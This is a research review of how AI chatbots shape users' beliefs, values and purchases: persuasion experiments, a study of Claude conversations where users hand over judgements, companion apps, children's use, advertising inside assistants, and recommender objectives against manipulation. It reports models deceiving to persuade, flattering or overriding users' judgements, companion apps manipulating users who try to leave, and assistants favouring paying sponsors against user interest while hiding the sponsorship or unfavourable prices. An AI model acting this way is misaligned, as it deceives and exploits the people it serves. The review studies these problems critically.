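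They also found little benefit from tailoring messages to the individual, which agrees with the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts. The 2025 study likewise found that personalisation mattered less than how developers train and instruct a model. Training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. One training method uses a second model, similar to the reward models that developers use to train assistants, to predict which of several draft replies will change the reader's mind most. The chatbot then sends that reply.

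These methods also tended to make the models less accurate. Such training rewards truth only when it is more convincing, and people in the 2026 experiments were poor judges of truth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number of claims.

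This weakens the case that open persuasion is harmless. Simon's distinction relies on people being able to inspect the reasons they are given, but few people could check 37 claims in 14 minutes. If many of the claims are false, people can know that someone is trying to persuade them and still be deceived about nearly everything that matters to the decision.

Persuasion doesn't have to come at the expense of accuracy. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans in which models were instructed to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. When the models were free to lie, they could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after the conversations that promoted the conspiracy. Telling the models to use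 only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every time. A later correction could also undo the false persuasion.

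## Everyday use of assistants and companions, 2025 and 2026

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers chose the subject and told the chatbot which side to take. People using an assistant at home choose the subject themselves, and some ask it who was right in a quarrel or whether to leave a partner. Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors studied such requests in *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic.

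They looked for three risks, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

- **Distorted beliefs.** The assistant leads the person to think that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- **Value judgements handed to the AI.** The person knows the facts but lets the assistant settle whether jobs matter more than wildlife.
- **Value-laden actions handed to the AI.** The person cares about the forest but has the assistant write their public comment, which may not express what they think.

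The study is unusual in asking about people's values, since most research on chatbots measures opinions or moods.

### How a model rated the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small model first discarded those with little bearing on the subject, such as routine technical work, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each for severity. The table gives an example of each severity level for value judgements, taken from the model's instructions.

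| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| None | Someone asks whether to leave a partner who doesn't share their hobby, and the assistant asks how much the mismatch affects their happiness. |
| Mild | Someone asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to a person after three dates, and the assistant calls it disrespectful and immature. |
| Moderate | Over eight messages about missing work for a sister's wedding, someone keeps asking whether they were wrong or selfish and whether they should feel guilty. |
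| Severe | Over several weeks, someone asks for about 30 verdicts on their divorce, parenting, career, politics and money, and tells the assistant they trust its judgement more than their own. |

The scale partly measures what users ask for, regardless of how the assistant replies. Under the instructions, it counts as severe if someone asks more than 40 times whether they are a good person, and the assistant's answers aren't specified. The instructions also exclude cases in which the assistant mainly agrees with a value judgement the user has already made. If a man complains for an hour that his colleague is selfish and the assistant agrees, the conversation would score "none". But that agreement could entrench a view he might otherwise have outgrown, as the therapy chatbot did with Charlie.

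To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, one for each risk and four for conditions that might make the risks worse. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. Coming within one level is a loose test, because a rater who always answered "mild" would pass it except when the correct rating was "severe". A separate check showed that the small model had wrongly discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk.

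### How common the risks were

Opus 4.5 found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two risks were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At least a moderate level of one of the three risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all conversations.

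Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The same calculation gives between 10,000 and 76,000 a day in which someone severely outsources their value judgements. A few heavy users could account for many of these conversations. The calculation also applies Claude's rates to other chatbots, though the researchers expect rates to vary a good deal between companies.

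Rates this low are also sensitive to small errors. If the process wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. A check on 50 conversations can't rule that out, and the researchers caution against treating their figures as precise.

Their descriptions of the conversations may be more useful than the counts. They had a model summarise groups of similar conversations, including 7,883 with a moderate or severe risk concerning value judgements. In these, users most often wanted a verdict on another person. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes told users to leave them, and users rarely argued. These requests tended to stay at the same level throughout a conversation, whereas distorted beliefs usually escalated because users treated each confirmation as proof and went on to a bigger claim.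 In some of the conversations about actions, Claude wrote out full romantic messages and specified how many hours to wait before sending them.

### Why a transcript can hardly show a change in values

All of these figures are for conversations in which someone's beliefs, judgements or actions could have become distorted. The researchers also looked for signs that this had happened, and found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018 per cent. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no case in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably become distorted.

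That result is only weak evidence that such changes don't happen. A case counted only if the user voiced regret or discomfort in the same conversation. The study examined each conversation separately, so it had no record of what the person cared about beforehand and would have missed a change that took six months of chats.

Most users who adopted distorted beliefs also showed no regret, but the model could still identify many of them because their claims were implausible. Someone who believes that intelligence agencies are sending them signals through a faulty phone is probably wrong, however they feel about the belief. There is no similar outside check for someone who has come to care less about loyalty and is content with the change, as Alice is.

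The researchers also could not properly test their detector for this kind of distortion because they found no clear examples. The detector does seem to have flagged some cases in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, since the paper reports how much users approved of those cases.

### Approval, training and the rise over 2025

That separate set contained more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average for conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks, and for those in which users had actually adopted distorted beliefs. It was well below average only when users had acted, or made value judgements, in ways they apparently regretted. Users therefore seem to give low ratings when they notice harm, but high ratings to some harmful conversations when they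 don't.

This fits what earlier experiments found about flattery, but it doesn't show that people liked these conversations because of the risk. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and a person in distress may have given a high rating out of gratitude for an answer. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (or reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit answers that took over the user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then took larger and larger samples of these answers and picked the one in each sample that the preference model scored highest. As the samples grew, answers that took over the user's judgement should have become more common if the preference model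 favoured them and rarer if it disfavoured them.

Their share barely changed, so training on these scores would probably neither cause nor cure the problem. The grader may have hidden a small effect, though, because it sometimes judged identical advice differently depending on whether the assistant had added a phrase such as "but you know best".

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over 2025, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10 per cent. Several explanations are possible:

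- People talked more about personal subjects. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those subjects.
- Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which may have behaved differently. But the increase took several months, and a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump.
- Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.
- As the models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them. Personal conversations would then make up more of the sample even if they had not become more common.

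The researchers could not separate these causes, and think that several probably contributed.

### When deferring is reasonable

Asking someone else to judge is often sensible. Sharma and colleagues give the example of patients, who depend on doctors both for treatment and for their understanding of their own health. Medicine manages the risk of this dependence through training and ethical rules, without asking patients to stop trusting doctors. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that adults sometimes choose to give another person authority over them, and that the high approval ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

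A woman who can't decide whether to report a friend for fraud might ask a priest, an aunt or Claude because she thinks the adviser will see the matter more clearly than she can while upset. She is still using her own judgement in deciding whom to trust. Relying on the adviser would pass Ammann's test as long as she chose to do so and could readily stop.

In the researchers' framework, by contrast, which draws on the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs may disempower them even if it is well intended. Many religious believers would disagree, because they think moral learning partly consists of trusting someone wiser. The scale's description of a severe case could fit a devoted student of a spiritual teacher. But the student usually knows the teacher's values, whereas someone using an assistant may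 have little idea which values its developer trained it to favour.

There is little evidence to justify deference by its results. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials from 2025, led by Hannah Rose Kirk and Lennart Luettgau, neither of which found lasting benefits to well-being from sustained use of AI. According to the title of Luettgau's paper, people "readily follow" AI's personal advice. The lack of lasting benefits matters less for moral advice, because someone who asks what is right may not expect the answer to make them happier.

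Deferring to an assistant is hardest to defend when a person can no longer stop. In the most severe cases of dependence, users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, worried about running out of messages and kept coming back after deciding to manage alone. The more users depended on Claude, the greater the risk that they would hand over their beliefs, judgements or actions to it. But people who already struggle to make decisions may also become more dependent, so this correlation doesn't show whether the dependence or the deference came first.

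### Companions and attachment

Developers design companion chatbots, such as Replika, to act as friends or romantic partners, but people also use general assistants in this way. Tech World BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025) reports a survey of more than 2,000 British adults by the government's AI Security Institute. A third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and one in 25 did so daily.

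*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) explains the appeal of AI companions through attachment theory, which holds that people become attached to a partner who seems safe and reliable. A chatbot is available at any hour, costs little and never seems annoyed at hearing the same worry again. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use companions, some participants became dependent after confiding their problems and repeatedly receiving support. One of them described feeling "really sad" about venting to an AI because they had no one else.

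Accounts like these can't establish whether the chatbot caused the dependence, and controlled studies have found a less consistent pattern. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, either by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavier use as well as the reverse.

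Everyone in that experiment used a chatbot, whereas *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial that compared Replika with a game involving no AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same trial, in which 183 participants either chatted with a companion or played word games each day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

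This result counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. But a simple comparison between two groups of about 90 people would reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is several times larger than most effects found in experiments on social media feeds. The average may also hide differences between people. Participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

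*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) distinguishes attachment from dependence. Attachment grew more among people who actively used an AI agent than in a comparison group, but self-reported dependence did not rise significantly overall. Dependence associated with withdrawal rose more among the active group's heaviest users. Fondness for a chatbot need not be harmful, but a person who is distressed without it is less free to stop using it.

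Some companies seem to make leaving harder on purpose. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye. The tactics, which included appeals to guilt and messages in which the character pretended to physically restrain the user, significantly increased engagement. By Ammann's test, this manipulation matters more than the user's affection for the app because it interferes with the user's ability to stop using it.

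None of these controlled studies had a change in values as a main outcome. They measured loneliness, social life, attachment, dependence and problematic use. Someone who talks to Replika every evening may become lonelier and still care as much as ever about friendship, while someone who comes to care less about friendship might feel less lonely as a result, which would count as an improvement on a loneliness scale. Researchers could tell these cases apart by also asking participants, before and after the study, how important friendship is in their lives.

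The Claude transcripts contain hints of the second possibility. In one group of conversations, users treated the AI as a spouse or soulmate, and a typical remark was "I no longer believe in real-world romance". This could reflect a change in what the person values, or a belief, formed after several bad relationships, that romance never works out. The person may have held that belief before using the app.

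### Children

Children have had less time than adults to form settled values, and many already use chatbots. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that 81 per cent of the children who used the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those, 53 per cent had used one for schoolwork and 9 per cent for company or to have someone to talk to. About a third of the children who used chatbots did so daily, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*.

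The 9 per cent may understate how many children confide in chatbots, because a child who asks for advice about a friend may not think of it as seeking company. Internet Matters' *Me, myself & AI* (2025) found that children, especially vulnerable ones, were turning to chatbots for advice and friendship. For *Do AI Companions Understand?* (2026), McStay and Bakir surveyed 1,009 British 13- to 18-year-olds who use AI companions, and most thought that the companions understand. McStay later wrote that British teenagers overwhelmingly use ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. Studies of romantic apps may therefore reveal less about most teenagers than studies of ordinary assistants would.

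Ofcom published a discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), on the same day as the survey. According to a summary by Children of the Digital Age, the paper considers risks beyond individual harmful messages, because a chatbot can seem attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance. For example, a child might keep asking a chatbot to settle arguments with friends. Even if every reply were harmless, the child might stop working things out with those friends directly. Researchers don't yet know how often this happens or what effect it has.

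Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) describes a study in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested ten AI systems in 180 conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Reviewers rated about one in 30 replies from mainstream systems as high-risk. Dedicated companions did worse than general assistants, and harmful replies became more likely as conversations went on, although no conversation lasted more than ten prompts. The results give some idea of what children might encounter, but no children took part and the study did not measure how the replies affect anyone.

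Ammann's test is already hard to apply to upbringing, but parents can usually find out what a child is learning from a teacher or a friend and, if they dislike it, step in on the child's behalf. When a child talks privately with an AI on a phone, the parents may never know that there is anything to correct.

Researchers could study how chatbots affect children's values much as Opree and colleagues studied television advertising, by surveying the same children twice, a year apart, about their chatbot use and what matters to them. The television surveys used an existing scale for materialism, but researchers studying chatbots would first have to decide which values to ask about. Concern for friends would be a sensible place to start.

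## Advertising inside assistants, 2024 to 2026

People who tell an assistant about their health, money and weekends also reveal much about what they might buy. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, so companies can pay to reach people who are asking it for advice. How easily users can notice and resist this influence depends on what the advertiser's payment changes.

### Four ways to sell influence

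Suppose a woman who has just taken up running asks an assistant which shoes to buy. The table shows four ways a company could make money by influencing her.

| Form | Example | What she can notice | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labelled advertisement beside the answer | The assistant compares three shoes, and a box underneath advertises a shop | That someone paid for the box, but not why she saw it | Ignore the box and use the answer |
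| A sponsored item within the answer | A manufacturer pays to have its shoe among the three, with a label | That this shoe is there for money, if she sees the label | Discount that shoe, though the payment may also have affected how the answer describes the other two |
| An answer shaped by an undisclosed sponsor | The assistant warns her that rival shoes wear out quickly, and no label appears | Very little from a single answer | Check other sources, if something makes her suspicious |
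| A system trained on revenue | The assistant has learned to mention equipment whenever people talk about fitness, because this increases sales | Almost nothing, since nobody paid for this particular answer | Switch to another assistant |

The labelled box leaves her the most control by Ammann's test, because she can look away from it but can't correct for a habit she doesn't know the assistant has.

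Researchers have already designed systems that let sponsors influence an assistant's answers. *Token-Level Advertising* (2026) describes one in which advertisers' bids change the generated text. Its test cases match a brand of adjustable dumbbells with questions about workouts, and a car-valuation service with questions about buying cars. Such an answer belongs in the second or third row, depending on whether the company tells the user about the bids.

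Companies can also train an advertising system on relevance instead of revenue. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes a conversational advertising agent whose developers collected 32,000 human judgements of whether an advertisement was relevant to a conversation. They trained a model on most of these judgements and tuned it to let through fewer irrelevant advertisements, even if it also blocked a few relevant ones. This protects users from annoyance, but relevant advertisements can still influence them.

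### Advertisements that pass for advice

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested how well people notice advertisements within answers. They told 179 Americans that the study was assessing a chatbot's personality, then had them use the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some participants got an ordinary chatbot. For the others, the system inferred their interests from the conversation, picked a product at random from ten that suited the topic, and instructed the chatbot to work it subtly into the answer. Half of these participants also saw a small "Sponsored" link under answers with advertisements.

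Between 67 and 88 per cent of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. For example, one participant asked for a story and got one that mentioned Marvel, which seemed relevant to the plot. About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. Several people asked the chatbot itself to explain or remove the advertisements, which suggests that people would look for controls in the conversation.

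Participants rated the chatbot's answers as most credible, helpful and convincing when it ran on GPT-4o, the better of the two models tested, and included unlabelled advertisements. Perhaps naming a product makes advice seem more specific. But each version of the chatbot had only about 30 users, so the ranking is uncertain. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to a separate set of questions, it gave lower scores to the answers with advertisements. After learning about the advertising, many participants called it manipulative and intrusive.

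*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured what people chose. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. The last column of the table shows what share of the books people named as promoted really were promoted, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

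| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books listed first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

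Chatting with the model made little difference until the researchers told it to sell the sponsored books. Labels and a warning did not significantly reduce the effect, much as pop-ups failed to protect viewers of political advertisements in Carrella and colleagues' study. The labels identified the sponsored books but did not disclose that the model was making the others sound worse. Sponsored books did best when the model described the other books flatly or added caveats about them. The researchers did not assign these tactics, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that labeling the sponsored item can leave much of the persuasion undisclosed.

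Salvi and colleagues also offered each participant a dollar instead of the book. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and repeated the offer. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, but hardly changed in the search group.

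This experiment comes close to testing Crisp's prediction that people who learned how an advertiser produced a want would keep the want but disown it. Most of those who first chose the book over the dollar did so again after learning about the promotion. But someone can keep a book and still resent how they came to choose it, so the experiment can't show how many disowned their choice. The stakes were also low, since nobody was spending their own money, and people might check more carefully before buying a car.

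### Models with a conflict of interest

Salvi and colleagues instructed their models to persuade, whereas Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when their operator only encourages them to favour sponsors. Most of their tests simulated a flight-booking service that earned commission from airlines the researchers picked at random for each trial. They tested 23 models from seven families on the main question, and fewer on some of the others.

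| Conflict | Result |
|---|---|
| Two flights are available, and the sponsored one costs nearly twice as much | 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time |
| The user asks to book a flight without a sponsor | Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored one |
| The model could exaggerate the sponsored flight's merits | The researchers detected no false facts, but some models usually described it more favourably |
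| The model could leave out the sponsorship | On average, 65% of answers that brought up a sponsored flight did so |
| The model could leave out an unfavourable price | On average, 21% of such answers did so |
| The user asks for help with a maths problem, and a study service is a sponsor | All ten models tested solved the problem, but seven also promoted the service |
| The user is in financial trouble, and a payday lender is a sponsor | Nine of ten models recommended the lender at least 60% of the time |

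In the payday-loan test, the models had instructions to promote the lender only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Most of them promoted this harmful sponsor, but Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the loans.

On average, the models also recommended the more expensive flight 64 per cent of the time to users whose job and circumstances suggested wealth, and 49 per cent of the time to users who seemed poor. This may be defensible, since the extra cost hurts a rich traveller less, but users can't see the judgement behind the recommendation. Wu and colleagues foresee people pretending to be richer or poorer to get a better deal. Even when the researchers stated that a user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the more expensive one about 21 per cent of the time.

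Operators could reduce the problem by telling models to act only for the customer, an instruction that made most models favour sponsors less. But two GPT models then favoured sponsors more, and the researchers don't explain why. Users may also have a remedy, provided they suspect that an answer needs correcting. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user's request of about thirty tokens, or word fragments, defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. Wu and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

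### How companies introduced advertisements

According to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of advertisements and AI "unsettling". OpenAI nevertheless announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. The test began in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults using the free version or Go, the cheapest subscription. An update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) then announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Early advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 each, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, but in May OpenAI opened a self-service system that let businesses buy advertisements directly, Coinlive reported.

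OpenAI chose the most visible of the four forms, a labelled box below the answer. It states that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that conversations stay private. Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search* adds that advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks but no transcripts, and that OpenAI keeps advertisements out of conversations on sensitive topics. Free users can turn the advertisements off if they accept fewer messages, but Go subscribers can't. ChatGPT shows no advertisements to people it identifies as minors.

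The advertisements match the topic of the conversation. Someone who asked for the best way to book a weekend away immediately saw offers from the travel company Expedia, according to MediaPost's *Marketers starting to identify first ChatGPT ads*. Advertisers can also write "context hints", short notes on the situations in which their product is useful. In an example from *CHO-Bench* (2026), hints for a meal-kit company might mention people who are planning a higher-protein diet or want a meal after strength training. Adding such hints in simulated rankings raised an advertisement by about one place on average. The hints mostly help a company find people who already want something, rather than persuade people to want it.

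Other companies have made different choices:

- **Microsoft.** By 2024 its Copilot assistant was using people's chat history to choose advertisements for them, according to Tang and colleagues.
- **Google.** It put advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. But two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google insisted that it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app, as Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, reported. In spring 2026 Search Engine Land noted that Google had not ruled them out.
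- **Anthropic.** It says that Claude will remain free of advertisements. *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* summarises its reasoning, which is that advertising suits many settings but a conversation with an AI should be a "place to think". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position as well, and promoted it before the Super Bowl with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

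### What an outside audit could see

In August 2026 Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an audit of OpenAI's advertising system. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups, and held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, about one ad for every 35 conversations. Most of the ads were for consumer goods, and they were generally clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised.

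Accounts representing poorer people were more likely to see advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98, so an additional $50,000 would cut the odds by nearly two-thirds. The auditors don't know why this happened and did not conclude that OpenAI targets poorer people. They found no significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

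The audit supports OpenAI's promise about where advertisements appear, but the company's promise that they don't influence answers is much harder to check. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users can't tell whether a company has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product. Comparing a few answers wouldn't settle the question, because recommendations often change when a request is repeated, as *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found in an audit of 1,536 answers to product questions. ChatGPT also expressed a personal preference in 79 per cent of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini. Users may take that preference for a settled opinion, though asking again might produce a different one. To detect whether advertising influences answers, researchers could ask the same questions many times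 on accounts with and without advertisements, before and after a company starts advertising, and count how often its products come up.

Checking will become harder still if assistants do people's shopping for them. These assistants use outside services, some of which include advertisements in their results. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of advertising on only 0.57 per cent of the 101,363 services that could be examined. But just 9.3 per cent of the 6,499 advertisements collected had an explicit sponsored label. The user sees a label only if the assistant passes it on. Earlier experiments cited in the paper found that a sponsored label makes an AI agent less likely to choose an item, which gives sellers a reason to leave the label off.

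### Changing a purchase and changing a value

If the new runner buys one brand of shoe instead of another, her values haven't changed. The same is true of the readers who picked a sponsored novel, since they were already looking for a book. Her values would change if she came to care more about owning good equipment than about running, and this would probably affect more than her choice of shoes. She might start to judge other runners by their equipment, or lose interest in hobbies that require none. None of the experiments on advertising in chat tested for this kind of change.

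The closest evidence is still the small link that Opree and colleagues found between television advertising and children's materialism. Assistants differ from television because people consult them while working out what they want. A lonely man might often ask an assistant how to spend his weekends. If the assistant were trained to increase revenue, it might suggest a restaurant, a concert or a games console more often than calling his brother. Each suggestion would be reasonable, but after a few years he might come to treat spending money as the natural answer to loneliness. A company could study this by randomly giving some free users an assistant without advertisements for a year, then asking both groups how much they value possessions, friends and free pastimes.

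Critics worry that advertising revenue will gradually push assistants towards persuading users on advertisers' behalf. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, dfewer argues that advertisers become a second, more lucrative customer, so the developer starts shaping users to suit advertisers instead of shaping the tool to suit users. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, persuasion more than doubled the rate at which people chose sponsored books compared with placement alone, so advertisers would presumably pay more for it. A company could move towards persuasion without deciding to deceive anyone, by testing many small changes and keeping those that earned more. OpenAI expects to test more ad formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users inside ChatGPT, but nothing in the audit shows that it has begun to adjust ChatGPT's answers.

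OpenAI defended advertisements to Axios by saying that they help give more people access to more powerful features (*OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). This is a serious benefit for someone who can't afford a subscription. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of a platform with no competitors, in which advertising can widen access but can also leave other users worse off, including those who pay to avoid it. If the audit's finding about income holds generally, poorer people also see more of the advertisements that pay for the access.

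Another reply is that companies have a financial reason to keep users' trust. People who learn that an assistant has been selling to them may leave, and Anthropic's campaign shows that rivals will invite them to. This gives companies a strong reason to avoid clumsy or intrusive advertising, but it protects users less from influence they don't notice. When Salvi and colleagues told their models to hide the persuasion, people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as chance would predict, and only 15 per cent reported noticing any bias. Users can't punish a company for hidden persuasion until a leak or an outside test exposes it.

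## Rules and designs meant to prevent illegitimate influence, 2021 to 2026

People can't guard against influence they don't notice, so some researchers want to stop systems from learning to exert it. Their main difficulty is choosing a baseline for comparison. To judge whether a system changes its users too much, or in the wrong way, they need some estimate of how those users would otherwise have developed.

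### Penalties for unnatural change

In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues used the natural preference shift for this purpose, meaning the way a user's preferences would have changed without the system. Ideally, they would have observed a user who could take in everything on the platform and decide freely what to come to like. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they approximated one with a user who sees a feed of random items. They then trained a recommender to maximise

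$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat r_t(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}})\Big]$$

- $\hat r_t(u_t)$ is the value of the item the user chose at step $t$, judged by the user's preferences at that moment.
- $\hat r_t(u_0)$ is the value of the same item by the preferences the user started with.
- $\hat r_t(u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}})$ is its value by the preferences the user would have had after a random feed.
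- $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two count. The researchers gave all three terms equal weight.

An item that only the changed user would enjoy scores badly on the second and third terms, so the system gains less by changing people's preferences. Users of the penalised long-horizon system chose items that scored 6.21 by their starting preferences, against −0.08 with the unpenalised system, and 4.57 by their natural-shift preferences, against −1.09. Some improvement was bound to happen because training rewarded these scores. The more useful finding is that the penalised system got only about 30 per cent less engagement (5.28 against 7.49).

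A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also estimated them with a model trained on records of what simulated users had clicked. The estimates ranked the systems in the right order but overrated the worst one. The items that one unpenalised system led users to choose had a true score of −1.83 under natural-shift preferences, but the model estimated 1.48. An auditor who relied on that estimate would have concluded that users whose preferences the system hadn't shifted would mildly like those items, when they would in fact dislike them.

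A random feed is also an odd proxy for natural conditions, since if two-thirds of a platform's videos are gossip, a random feed is mostly gossip. The penalty also applies to welcome changes, and Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that causal analysis alone can't distinguish these from unwelcome ones. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, so a recommender that got him to like them would be helping him. They suggest that a recommender should predict how an item would change someone and ask permission before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. They concede that a system might first change which preferences people want to have and then get their consent. The recommender would also need to predict how each item affects each person, which nobody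 can do well.

### Four objectives and the pull towards doing nothing

In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for a system whose user's preferences can change. This report has already described those based on the user's first, current or final preferences. The table covers four others designed to address influence more directly.

| Objective | What it prevents | What it costs |
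|---|---|---|
| Judge each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system | The system gains nothing by creating a user who is easier to please, and it doesn't hold people to their starting preferences | It gives up on helping people develop better than they would have alone, and some harmful influence can still pay |
| Maximise current satisfaction, but only in ways that leave the person's preferences developing as they would have anyway | All influence on preferences | A tutor or therapy chatbot could hardly do its job |
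| Judge everything by one privileged set of preferences | Rewards for satisfying a self the designer considers corrupted | Someone has to decide which preferences are the right ones, and serving them may still change the person |
| Act only if every set of preferences the person could reach would rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Harm by the lights of any version of the person | Often nothing but inaction qualifies |

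Judging by a person's natural preferences, or by a designer's decision about which preferences to privilege, can still go wrong. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it. A system that judges by his natural preferences, or whose designer chose to privilege his ambition, will therefore push him into poetry.

The last objective forbids an action if any version of the person that the system could produce would rate it worse than doing nothing. Suppose an exercise assistant could leave its user either keen or reluctant, and doing nothing scores zero. A daily reminder is worth 5 to the keen version and −1 to the reluctant one, so the rule forbids it. A weekly reminder is worth 2 to the keen version and 0 to the reluctant one, so the rule allows it. But if the assistant could also make the user resent all reminders, it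 could not send any, even if the user never came to resent them. The rule therefore becomes more restrictive as a system becomes able to produce more states of mind.

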